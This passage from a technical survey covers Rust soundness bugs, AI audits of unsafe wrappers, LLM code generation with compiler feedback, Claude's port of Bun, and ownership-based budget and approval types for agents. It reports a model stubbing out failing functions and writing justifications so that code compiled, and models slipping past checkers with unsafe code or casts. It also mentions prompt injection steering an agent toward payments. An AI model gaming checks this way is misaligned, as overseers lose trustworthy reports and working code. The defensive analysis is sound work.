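The function takes a reference with the lifetime `'old` and returns it with the lifetime `'new`, which is safe only if `'old` lasts at least as long as `'new`. The first argument ensures this because it is a reference, valid for `'new`, to another reference that is valid for `'old`, and a reference cannot validly outlive what it refers to. The compiler is therefore right to accept the function. The bug appears when a program stores the function in a variable and calls it from there, because in some cases the compiler then fails to check how the two lifetimes relate. The program can pass in a reference to a local variable and get back one that the compiler treats as valid until the program ends.

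Rust's developers have fixed the simplest version of this bug, but a slight variation still works. The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system, explains that naive fixes would make the compiler reject some safe code. A proper fix requires a new trait solver, the part of the compiler that works out which types have which traits. In August, the compiler developer lcnr announced in *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (2026) that the new solver was on by default in the experimental compiler. *Monthly updates* (2026) from Hexcat, a company of Rust compiler engineers, report that the developers have proposed it for version 1.101, the next release. The fix also depends on a new way of representing lifetime constraints, which was still in progress in September.

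The program in the Russian forum thread mentioned earlier exploits another bug, which is 11 years old. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains that a type can require its contents to stay valid for the whole run, but the compiler doesn't enforce this when a program assigns to one of the type's fields. Cleanup code that relies on the requirement can then save a short-lived reference somewhere permanent. Rust's developers gave the bug high priority but did not rate it critical, reasoning that a bug nobody had found in all that time can't be easy to hit. They also note that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious cleanup code.

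Language models are now finding more of these bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for violations of a program's implicit rules. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and it produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads freed memory because of a compiler bug more than seven years old.

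According to the Rust Project, the known soundness bugs have rarely if ever affected production systems. Programmers are unlikely to trigger them by accident, but someone who wants to get a harmful program past the compiler can search for them. The bugs therefore matter more when the compiler is used to constrain an untrusted author, human or AI, than when it is used to catch honest mistakes.

### Android's vulnerability figures

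Vander Stoep reported in November 2025 that Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, with about 4% of the code in unsafe blocks. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability there, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Engineers fixed it before any public release and assigned it CVE-2025-48530 so the patch would get priority. Android's default memory allocator would also have made the bug impossible to exploit, because it surrounds large allocations with guard pages that trigger a crash if the program accesses them.

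One bug in 5 million lines is 0.2 per million, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Vander Stoep describes this as a more than 1000-fold reduction.

The exact rate is uncertain because it is estimated from a single bug. If bugs turn up independently, a count of one is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with an expected count of about 0.03 to 5.6, or 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. But even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure, so chance can't explain the gap.

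A more serious problem is that the count includes only discovered bugs. Much of the Rust code is recent, so people have had less time to find its bugs, while the C and C++ figure comes from historical data. Developers may also have used the two languages for different kinds of component. These differences could shrink the gap considerably, but they would have to be enormous to close it. If the Rust code contained a hundred undiscovered vulnerabilities, its rate would be about 20 per million lines, still a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

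Unsafe blocks make up four percent of the 5 million lines, or 200,000 lines. At the C and C++ rate, those would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because most checks still apply in unsafe blocks, safe wrappers let programmers reason about each block locally, and reviewers look at unsafe code more closely.

### AI agents that audit safe wrappers

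Momeu and Sen tested how well AI agents can find unsound wrappers around C and C++ code. They began with 24 audits of git2, a Rust wrapper for the C library libgit2. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out six, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, carried out the other 18. Some agents received only a request to look for defects, while others also got guidance such as a list of common hazards, rules about evidence or a target number of findings. The agents could read the Rust and C code, write test programs, and run them under sanitizers, which detect memory errors and data races at runtime.

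The audits cost $87 and produced 838 findings, many of them repeats. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, graded the findings without knowing which agent had produced them, and marked only one as false. No person graded them, and the grading model came from the same company as one of the auditors. However, agents reran the 33 test programs from a random sample of findings, and 31 fully reproduced the reported result.

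One of the bugs was a data race. Two threads must not use the same libgit2 repository at once, so git2 marks its repository type as `Send` but not `Sync`. It also marked `Diff`, a comparison between two versions of the files, as `Send`, although a `Diff` contains a pointer to the repository. A safe program could therefore move a `Diff` to another thread while the first thread was still using the repository. A sanitizer reported a data race in all ten test runs, but without the sanitizer the program finished normally. The maintainers fixed the bug by removing `Send` from `Diff`.

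Momeu and Sen then audited 16 widely used packages, including wrappers for the encryption library OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the JavaScript engine V8. They confirmed 284 defects:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Undefined behaviour | 225 |
| Unsafe function with insufficient documented conditions | 36 |
| Behaviour that differs from the wrapped code | 23 |

In 202 of the 225 cases of undefined behaviour, the test program contained no unsafe code. The most common causes were values that crossed the language boundary unchecked (66 cases) and references or pointers that outlived the memory they pointed to (60). The median audit cost $44. Momeu and Sen reported 83 of the defects; the maintainers have fixed 26 and rejected none. A single audit of the Linux kernel's Rust code found another 15 defects, 11 of them undefined behaviour, but did not show that an ordinary program could trigger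 any of them.

Most of these 284 bugs cause harm only if a program uses the wrapper in an unusual way. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, cautions that raw counts are hard to compare because the two communities treat potential memory vulnerabilities differently. Rust programmers consider a safe function defective if any program the compiler accepts could misuse it, whereas C programmers would often blame the caller.

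The audits also miss bugs. Of the 51 defects in git2 that were not already public, 15 turned up in only one of the 24 audits. Several cheap audits together find more than any one of them, but even a long series that finds nothing does not prove that a wrapper is sound. A RustBelt-style proof would show soundness, but it would require much more work on each library.

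## Rust code written by language models

Developers can let a language model write Rust and have the compiler reject every draft that breaks the ownership rules. How much this helps depends on how often models can write code that compiles and what errors remain in that code.

### Which errors models make

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote them to solve programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. The models made the same number of attempts in each language, but 23,416 Rust programs did not compile, compared with 6,996 Java programs.

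The researchers had another model label each error with its cause. On a sample that people had also labelled, it matched them for 91% of the Rust programs that failed to compile. With an ordinary prompt, the compilation errors in Rust broke down like this:

| Cause | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched types | 5,616 | 43.4% |
| Missing import | 2,656 | 20.5% |
| Ownership or lifetimes | 2,165 | 16.7% |
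| Missing trait or ambiguous type | 784 | 6.1% |
| Everything else | 1,721 | 13.3% |

About one error in six therefore concerned ownership or lifetimes. That may understate the difficulty, because the compiler normally checks borrows only in functions whose types are already correct, so a type error can hide a borrowing error. However, most of the seven models were small, all are now old, and newer models make fewer mistakes of every kind.

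The models also tried to repair their programs after seeing what had gone wrong. They removed about two thirds of the ownership errors, but only 12.9% of the repaired programs passed all their tests.

### Feedback after a full draft

The simplest way to use the compiler is to let the model finish, compile the result and return any error messages to the model. This function, a shortened version of an example in Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, removes a four-letter tag from the start of a message and reports whether the tag was "HIGH":

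```rust
fn is_urgent(msg: &mut String) -> bool {
    let tag = &msg[..4];                  // line 2
    msg.drain(..4);                       // line 3: error E0502
    let urgent = tag.starts_with("HIGH"); // line 4
    println!("{msg}");
    urgent
}
```

As in the vector example, the mistake is that line 3 needs exclusive access to the message while `tag` still borrows part of it. A program adds the draft and the compiler's error to the model's prompt and asks for a new version. The model can then change line 2 to `msg[..4].to_string()`, which copies the tag, and the function compiles. The program repeats these steps until the compiler accepts a draft or the attempts run out.

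*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate loop to translate C into Rust. It sorts failures into syntax errors, ownership errors and wrong output, and adds repair advice for the particular error to the prompt. It also adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The temperature is low for syntax errors, which usually have one obvious fix, higher for ownership errors, which may require a different data structure, and highest for programs that compile but give wrong answers.

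One example is a C program that reads words in a loop and collects them in a list. A model that imitates the C code in Rust stores references to a string that Rust frees at the end of each pass through the loop, so the compiler rejects the code. To fix this, the model has to change the list's type from `Vec<&str>` to `Vec<String>`, so that the list owns its words. Small edits to the line that stores the references don't help.

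Liu and colleagues tested the loop on 104 contest problems with an old, small model, GPT-4o mini. On average, 95.5% of the translations compiled, and 81.1% also gave the right output on every test. Without the loop, the same model would be expected to solve only 70.6% of the problems, even with 100 independent attempts at each. The error messages therefore helped the model more than many fresh attempts would have.

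This method's weakness is that the feedback comes late. A model that makes a mistake on line 4 of a long file may write hundreds of lines that depend on it. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that the compiler produced an average of 13.8 error messages for a finished draft, and sometimes several hundred.

### Blocking invalid tokens

At the other extreme, a checker can intervene at every token. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, did this for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

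1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token.
2. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities.
3. A checker determines whether the draft, with that token added, could still become a complete program with correct types.
4. If it could, the program keeps the token. If not, the program sets that token's probability to zero and returns to step 2.

The model can end its output only when the program is complete and its types are correct. It runs only once for each token kept in the program, which limits the computation that checking adds. With the smallest model tested, the first token picked was valid 99.4% of the time.

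Step 3 is the most difficult because the type checker must account for everything that might follow, whereas an ordinary one handles a complete program. Suppose the draft ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The draft can still be completed correctly, because the model could continue with `.toString()`. The checker detects this by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. The edge for `.toString` leads from "number" to a function that returns text, and the edge for calling that function leads to text. The checker therefore allows a full stop after `num` but blocks a comma, which would end the argument while it was still a number.

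Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on two standard sets of short programming tasks. When the models wrote new functions, the method reduced compilation errors by 75% on one set and 56% on the other. Checking syntax alone would have removed at most 9% and 5% of the errors. Because their checker covers only part of TypeScript, they kept every program that compiled without the method and applied it only to the rest.

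The gains in correctness were much smaller. The share of new functions that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms, and for one mid-sized model it rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. Some outputs also ended before forming a valid program. When the checker stopped CodeLlama from calling a nonexistent `sort` function on a number, the model called `toString` instead and kept chaining function calls until it reached the length limit.

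Blocking tokens would work badly on `is_urgent`. After `let urgent = tag`, the draft can still become valid code, because `tag` might be the start of a longer name, such as a function defined further down. The checker would block a `.` here, because it would commit the model to using the variable `tag`. But the mistake is on line 2, which the model can no longer change, and the model gets no explanation of why the `.` was blocked. It has to continue with an unlikely name that starts with "tag".

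Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues know of no such system for Rust. Building one would mean reimplementing much of the Rust compiler, whose relevant code exceeds 600,000 lines. It would also require access to the model's token probabilities, which companies generally don't offer for their best models.

### Feedback on a partial draft

Generative compilation, the method Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues propose, checks drafts while the model is still writing but uses the ordinary Rust compiler. A program they call a sealor turns the unfinished draft into a complete program. If the model has just written `let urgent = tag.`, the sealor produces:

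```rust
fn is_urgent(msg: &mut String) -> bool {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    &tag;
    hole()
}
```

The sealor keeps the finished lines and reduces the unfinished one to what is already certain, its use of `tag`. It then adds a placeholder and the closing brace. The function `hole` is declared to return whatever type the context requires. Its body only panics, which doesn't matter because nobody runs this program. The compiler reports the borrowing conflict, and the system translates the error's position back to the original draft. The model then starts again with the draft and the error in its prompt, so it can correct line 2.

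Other constructs, such as loops, need more care. If a loop moves a value and doesn't replace it, the compiler reports an error because a second pass would use the moved value. In an unfinished loop, the model may still be about to write the replacement. The sealor therefore ends the loop body with a panic, which rules out a second pass and prevents the error.

A checker that blocks tokens must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a draft with no valid completion, because the model cannot go back. Generative compilation can miss such drafts, since the compiler checks the finished program anyway. It is instead designed never to reject a draft that could still be completed, because that would make the model repair code that wasn't broken. There is a machine-checked proof of this property for a corrected version of Pearce's small model of Rust, but only informal arguments for the full language.

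They evaluated seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on two kinds of task. One was to translate 20 C libraries into Rust. These came from a benchmark of 100, from which the researchers had dropped the roughly 80 that Opus and GPT could already translate without any feedback. The other was to write 30 small programs using libraries whose interfaces had recently changed, so that what the models had learned in training was out of date. The prompts forbade unsafe code. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the results were:

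| | No feedback | Feedback on full drafts | Feedback on partial and full drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Compiles but fails tests | 7.7% | 19.8% | 23.9% |
| Passes tests | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from ordinary feedback on full drafts. Checking partial drafts removes another third of the compilation failures and saves time, because models don't finish writing files that can't compile. The system reported errors a median of 3 lines after the line the compiler would eventually identify, compared with 89 lines for full-draft feedback. The smallest model gained nothing on the updated libraries, and weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning.

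As feedback improves, more programs compile and more are correct, but the share that compile and are still wrong (the middle row of the table) also rises, from 8% to 24%. Fewer than half of the additional programs that compiled because of feedback on partial drafts passed their tests.

### The port of Bun

The largest public test of these ideas is the translation into Rust of Bun, a tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists a long series of use-after-free bugs, double frees and leaks that he was tired of fixing one at a time. Safe Rust would turn many of them into compiler errors. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the translation. Anthropic had acquired Bun in December 2025, so the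 account comes from inside the company that sells the model.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner wanted a close translation that his team would still recognise, so he and Claude first wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Because Zig has no lifetimes, instances of Claude traced how the program used every field of every data structure and recorded a suitable Rust lifetime for each in a shared table. After a trial on three files, about 64 instances working in parallel translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust and two others looked for mistakes.

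Sumner had forbidden the instances to run the compiler at this stage because it was too slow, an extreme case of delaying feedback until after a full draft. When the compiler ran, it reported about 16,000 errors. A script saved them to a file, grouped by crate (the unit in which Rust compiles code), and the instances used the file as a job list. For each batch of errors, one instance wrote fixes, two reviewed them and a fourth applied the corrections.

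The translation was only half done when it passed the compiler's checks. The program first failed to link, then panicked as soon as it started. An existing test suite with more than a million individual checks made the project feasible. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still failed. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, 11 days after starting, when every test passed on all six platforms. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

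The Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig release. In one test, which packages the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Sumner attributes part of the improvement to Rust's automatic cleanup and part to better tools for tracking leaks. Prisma, a company that runs the Rust version in production, reports that ownership eliminated a class of cleanup mistakes and that the compiler flagged real problems. Willison (2026) found that, as of 19 July, the latest numbered release of Bun on GitHub was still the Zig version, although Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code already contained a preview of the Rust version.

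### Code that compiles but misses the point

When Sumner asked for all the crates to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right signature but don't do the work. A function whose body is `todo!()` compiles whatever its return type, because code that panics never has to produce a value. `hole` fits anywhere in a sealed draft for the same reason. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner noticed both habits while reading the output and told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

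A model can also get around the borrow checker with unsafe code. Liu and colleagues observe that when simple repairs fail, models resort to unsafe blocks or to `Box::leak`, a function that gives up ownership of a value without freeing it. *Heimdall* (2026) describes the same tendency in translations of eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The Rust library Aya offers typed functions for eBPF, but every model tested wrote programs that bypassed these functions. Some of the programs turned a plain number into a function pointer and called it. Such programs passed both the Rust compiler and the kernel's verifier. A simple tool caught them by searching the source text for forbidden patterns; it rejects any match and reports the broken rule to the model.

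The most instructive case is a bug in Bun that involved no attempt to get around the checker at all. In simplified form, the code was:

```rust
{
    let mut pipe: Box<Pipe> = take_pipe();
    pipe.close(on_closed);   // asks a C library to close the pipe
}                            // Rust frees the pipe here
```

The C library keeps the pipe's address, closes the pipe a moment later and then calls `on_closed`, which frees the memory. But `pipe` owns that memory and goes out of scope at the closing brace, so Rust has already freed it. The library uses freed memory, and `on_closed` frees it a second time. The port was meant to eliminate both kinds of bug. The compiler accepted the code because the signature of `close` didn't show that the library would keep the address.

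A second instance of Claude found the bug before the merge. It had received only the changed lines, without the first instance's reasoning, and an instruction to assume that the code was wrong. The fix was to call `Box::leak`, so that only `on_closed` would free the pipe. `Box::leak` serves as a shortcut elsewhere but was correct here, so a ban on suspicious functions cannot replace an understanding of which code is supposed to free what.

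The compiler, reviewers and tests missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says that most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates its argument, but release builds in Rust omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in debug builds but broke for some users of release builds.

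Another regression occurred because Claude had left a placeholder value of 64 in place of 2,048. This lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and large projects reached the limit. Those projects also hit an old off-by-one error copied from the Zig code. Rust's runtime check stopped the program at that error, whereas the Zig version, as built for macOS and Linux, would have written past the end of the array.

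### The unsafe code in Bun

A close translation of Zig carries over many raw pointers. Bun (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in an audit published on 21 May, a week after the merge. About two thirds were there because of performance, the Zig original or calls to other languages. According to the audit, safe code could replace about 9,300 of the 13,365 blocks, and about 4,000 would have to stay.

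AI systems carried out the audit. Two of them classified blocks by independently answering the same questions, and a third settled disagreements by consulting the code. They classified blocks individually only in the four largest groups. The figures for the other groups are estimates, so the total of 9,300 is a rough guide to how much work remains.

The audit also found safe functions that were unsound. It recommended repairing these first, although doing so would not reduce the number of unsafe blocks. A project could reduce that number without becoming any safer if it removed only harmless blocks.

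In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the keyword `unsafe`, so most of the removable blocks were probably still there. Unsafe code made up about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, roughly the same share as in Android, and 78% of the blocks were a single line. Some of Bun's unsafe code is permanent because Bun depends on a JavaScript engine written in C++.

The team has added several runtime checks for this code, including Miri, an interpreter that reports undefined behaviour as a Rust program runs. According to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), a changelog entry from three days after the merge, the change that introduced Miri also fixed a serious bug in which references to the same memory conflicted. Miri checks only selected pure-Rust crates, and only the cases the tests exercise.

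### What compilation establishes

Rust guarantees memory safety for programs without unsafe code, barring faults in the compiler or libraries, whether the author is an expert, a weak model or a model following an attacker's instructions. Nobody has to understand how the model arrived at the code. Developers still need tests, review or a proof that the code meets a specification to establish that the program does its job.

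The guarantee disappears if the model is free to write unsafe code. A prompt can forbid it, like the ones Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used, but the model may not comply. The compiler can enforce the ban. If a crate has the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top, the compiler rejects every unsafe block in it. In the experiments in *LLM4C2Rust* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini often added this line without being told to, yet it was less reliable than other models at producing memory-safe translations. Since a model that edits the code could delete the line, it is better to put the rule in the build command, where the model cannot change it.

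A ban on unsafe code covers one crate, not the libraries it calls. A project like Bun cannot apply the ban everywhere, but it can confine calls to C and C++ to a few crates and forbid unsafe code in the rest. People or other models then have to audit only those few crates closely. Momeu and Sen studied such audits and found that agents already understood the typical bugs at the boundary with C but lacked direction. They did better with named objectives, rules for sorting their findings and a stated target.

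## Budgets and permissions as values that can be used only once

An agent calls a language model repeatedly, and its operator pays for each call. If the agent gets stuck retrying a failed step, the bill can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public bug reports of 21 projects. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days, and the worst case cost one user about $2,150.

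Khan's remedy uses the rule that stops a Rust program from freeing a vector twice. If a spending limit is a value that has one owner and can't be copied, the compiler can reject a program that uses it twice. A person's approval of a single payment can work the same way.

### Typestate and the Move language

Programmers have used types to control more than memory for decades. In typestate, a value has a different type at each step of a protocol, and each type offers only the operations allowed at that step. *Typed Design Patterns for the Functional Era* (2023) traces the technique to a 1986 paper by Strom and Yemini and gives the example of a file. An open file has a `read` method and a `close` method that consumes the file, so a program that closes the file and then reads it does not compile. Typestate suits Rust because ownership stops the program from using the old name for the file after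 closing it, which most languages would allow. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) points out that the borrow checker prevents a program from repeating a step that consumes its value.

The Move language applies ownership to money in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain. *Resources* (Blackshear, Dill and colleagues, 2020) compares Move with older contract languages by writing a simple bank in each. In the older languages, the bank keeps a table of how much it owes each customer, and the programmer must remember to update the table exactly once per transaction. Attackers stole over $60 million from one real contract that paid out before it updated its table.

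In the Move version, `deposit` consumes the customer's coins and returns a value of type `Credit`, and `withdraw` consumes the `Credit` and returns coins. Because `withdraw` consumes it, nobody can use the same `Credit` twice. The `Credit` is also the permission to withdraw, so Alice can give hers to Bob to let him take out her money, and the bank's code doesn't have to change.

Move lets the programmer choose whether values of each type can be copied or discarded. According to The Move Book, copying a value requires its type to have the `copy` ability, and discarding it requires the `drop` ability. A type with `drop` but not `copy` is affine, like a Rust vector. A type with neither is linear, so the program must use every value of that type.

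Linear types suit debts such as flash loans, in which a borrower takes money without collateral and must repay it within the same transaction. Trail of Bits' *How Sui Move rethinks flash loan security* (2025) describes a lender whose loan function returns the coins together with a receipt that has no abilities, which means the borrower can't copy, store or discard it. The borrower can only get rid of the receipt by passing it to the repayment function along with the money. If a receipt is left over at the end, the transaction fails and the loan is cancelled. The type forces the borrower to call the repayment function, but that function still has to check the amount repaid at runtime.

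These guarantees depend on Move's checker, as Rust's do on its compiler. Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Bug* describes a flaw that auditors found in Move's checker in 2023. The checker missed a jump at the end of any function with exactly 65,534 instructions. An attacker could have used this to discard a loan receipt and keep the money. Developers fixed the bug on the Sui blockchain within days.

### A budget type in Rust

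A budget in Rust needs only a few lines:

```rust
pub struct Budget { cents: u64 }

impl Budget {
    pub fn spend(self, cost: u64) -> Result<Budget, Budget> {
        if cost > self.cents { return Err(self); }
        Ok(Budget { cents: self.cents - cost })
    }
    pub fn split(self, share: u64) -> Result<(Budget, Budget), Budget> {
        if share > self.cents { return Err(self); }
        Ok((Budget { cents: share }, Budget { cents: self.cents - share }))
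    }
    pub fn merge(self, other: Budget) -> Budget {
        Budget { cents: self.cents + other.cents }
    }
}
```

All three methods take `self` without an `&`, so calling one moves the budget into it. `spend` returns a new budget with what remains or, if there isn't enough money, an error containing the old budget. `split` divides a budget in two, and `merge` joins two into one. The type has no `clone` method. The field `cents` is private, so code in other modules can't change the amount or write `Budget { cents: 1000000 }`.

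The compiler rejects this attempt to spend one budget twice:

```rust
fn two_calls(budget: Budget) -> Result<Budget, Budget> {
    let rest = budget.spend(30)?;
    budget.spend(30)               // error E0382: budget has moved
}
```

The `?` passes any error to the caller. If `budget` were an ordinary copyable value of 50, each line would draw on the full 50 cents and the function would spend 60. Since `budget` can be used only once, the programmer has to write `rest.spend(30)`, which fails at runtime because only 20 cents remain.

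The second mistake involves sub-agents, which are agents that another agent or program starts to handle part of a task:

```rust
fn research(budget: Budget) -> Result<Budget, Budget> {
    let (search, write) = budget.split(40)?;
    start_agent("search", search);
    start_agent("write", write);
    budget.spend(10)               // error E0382: budget has moved
}
```

The two sub-agents now hold all the money. If the parent needs some, it must split off a share for itself before dividing the rest. It can later merge whatever the sub-agents return.

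The compiler checks the program that runs the agent, and the language model never handles a `Budget`. The check helps only if the function that calls the model requires a `Budget` as an argument. Otherwise a programmer can forget to deduct a call from the budget.

Affine types suit budgets better than linear ones because leaving money unspent does no harm. An agent may finish its task under budget, or a function may stop early because of an unrelated error. The programmer would have to dispose of the remainder of a linear budget explicitly on every such path, whereas Rust drops the remainder of an affine one automatically, and the agent can only spend less than its limit. Khan chose affine types for this reason, although Rust does not offer linear types.

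### Reserving money before each call

Nobody knows exactly what a call to a language model will cost until it ends, because the price depends on how much the model writes. Khan's library therefore estimates the highest possible cost and reserves that amount before the call. The input estimate starts from the input's length in bytes, since a token normally covers at least one byte, and the output estimate assumes the longest reply the request allows. If the budget can't cover the total, the library refuses the call. Otherwise it makes the call and refunds any part of the reservation the provider didn't charge.

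Let B be the initial budget, cᵢ the true cost of call i, and rᵢ the amount the library deducts for it after any refund. The agent stays within its limit if

Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B

The second inequality follows from subtraction and from the rule that nobody can copy the budget. The first depends on the estimate being high enough, the prices being current and the provider reporting its charges honestly, none of which the compiler can check. Roberg and Claude write in *Linear Types for Agent Safety* that an agent with a budget of 5,000 units "mathematically cannot" exceed it. That is true of the units the program counts, but the provider's bill in dollars can still exceed the budget.

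### Three sub-agents with one budget

Khan first checked that the compiler enforces the rules, using nine small programs that each break one of them, for example by cloning a budget or creating one without authorisation. The compiler rejected all nine with the expected errors.

The main experiment ran three sub-agents at the same time on a shared budget. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent in most versions, and the program estimated 31.

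| Version | Limit | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

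The first version has the same fault as the two withdrawals from one bank balance described earlier. All three sub-agents check that 31 units are available before any of them has recorded what it used. The second version reserves the 31 units while it holds the lock, so the other two find only 29 left. The last version does the same in Rust, with a much shorter prompt that used 1 unit.

Khan translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected each one. But a correct lock prevented overspending just as well as the `Budget` type did. The type's advantage is that the programmer doesn't have to remember to use the lock. A Rust programmer who ignores `Budget` and keeps the total in a shared number can still reproduce the Python bug in code that compiles.

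With a limit of 60, the sub-agents did less useful work under the split budget than under the locked counter. Each received 20 units but needed an estimated 31, so none ran. The programmer could have given one a larger share, but only by deciding to in advance.

Khan set the temperature to zero, which made the 30 runs of each version nearly identical, so they are not 30 independent tests. The faulty version overspends only when the limit is below the 69 units that three calls use. The experiment shows how the bug works but provides little evidence of how often it occurs.

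### Where the budget type doesn't help

For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did as well as the Rust library and never overspent in 30 runs. Khan also compared the library with five existing tools, all of which went over the limit in every run. Those tools count steps or check the cost only after a call, so the library's advantage over them came from checking the cost before the call, which the counter also does.

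The estimate is very conservative. Over 5,190 calls, the library reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost (median 2.5), so it may refuse calls that would have fit within the agent's budget. Having the provider count the tokens is more exact but adds about one to two seconds to each call.

The bound doesn't hold for reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Khan notes that providers charge for this text but that the limit on reply length doesn't cover it. The hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. For these models, which now include many of the leading ones, Khan recommends the provider's own limits on reasoning as the main control.

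The refunds are another weakness because they rely on what the provider reports. In a simulation where the provider reported half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the limit. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the accounts with the true charges after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%.

Some code must also create the first budget, and any code that can do so can create more. Khan restricts budget creation to a short list of approved files, but the list doesn't stop unsafe code in other libraries from forging a budget. The guarantee also covers only one running program. If two servers read the same budget from a database, each has its own copy, and Rust can't detect that both copies represent the same money.

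Khan's full catalogue has 110 entries: the 63 incidents and 47 others, mostly feature requests and gaps that maintainers acknowledged. By Khan's count, the type itself fixes only about 12 of the 110, all cases where a framework had no working spending limit. A plain counter would have fixed many of these too, although a later code change could remove it unnoticed. The largest group, with 27 entries, involves agents that kept retrying. A budget stops such an agent when the money runs out but doesn't fix the cause of the retries.

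None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, so each would have to rewrite its code to use the type. Khan also chose projects partly because their users had reported cost problems. The catalogue therefore shows that overspending recurs in many projects, but not how common it is.

### Approvals for a single action

An approval can also be a value that a program uses up. The following code combines ownership with typestate so that an agent's payments need their owner's consent:

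```rust
pub struct Draft { payee: String, cents: u64 }
pub struct Approved { payee: String, cents: u64 }

impl Draft {
    pub fn ask_owner(self) -> Option<Approved> {
        if owner_agrees(&self.payee, self.cents) {
            Some(Approved { payee: self.payee, cents: self.cents })
        } else {
            None
        }
    }
}

impl Approved {
    pub fn send(self) { bank_transfer(&self.payee, self.cents) }
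}
```

When the model requests a payment, the program creates a `Draft`. A `Draft` has no `send` method, so code that tries to send the payment without first asking the owner doesn't compile. `send` consumes the `Approved` value, so the program can't pay twice on one approval. The fields are private, so other modules can't change the payee or the amount after the owner has agreed.

Here the approval and the payment are one value. If they were separate, the program would also have to check that they belong together. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #8* describes a January 2026 attack on Pawtato, a gaming platform on Sui that had left out such a check. One of its functions gave administrator rights to anyone who presented an `UpgradeCap`, without checking which program it was for. An `UpgradeCap` is a permission to update a published program, and everyone who publishes a program on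 Sui receives one. The attacker used one from an unrelated program to become an administrator and create game tokens at will. The permission was genuine and its owner had presented it, so the attack didn't violate Move's ownership rules.

### Valid permissions and bad decisions

Ownership keeps track of who holds a permission and whether it has been used, but not whether using it is wise. An agent can spend its whole budget on useless searches without breaking a rule. If a prompt injection leads the model to request a payment to an attacker, the program creates a valid `Draft`, and only the owner can stop the payment, by noticing the problem and refusing approval. The model can also make the same request ten times. Each request creates a new `Draft` that the owner must approve or reject, and an owner who is tired of answering may approve one.

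The arithmetic behind a transfer can also be wrong. In May 2025, an attacker took over $200 million from Cetus, an exchange written in Move. Dedaub's *$200M Cetus AMM Hack* traces the theft to a function that calculated how many tokens a customer must pay for a share in a pool of assets. A faulty overflow check let through a number that was too large, and the next operation cut off its highest digits, so the function priced an enormous share at a single unit of the token. The attacker paid that price, cashed in the share and repaid the tokens borrowed to start the attack, all without copying or forging a coin.

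## Type-checking an agent's actions before they run

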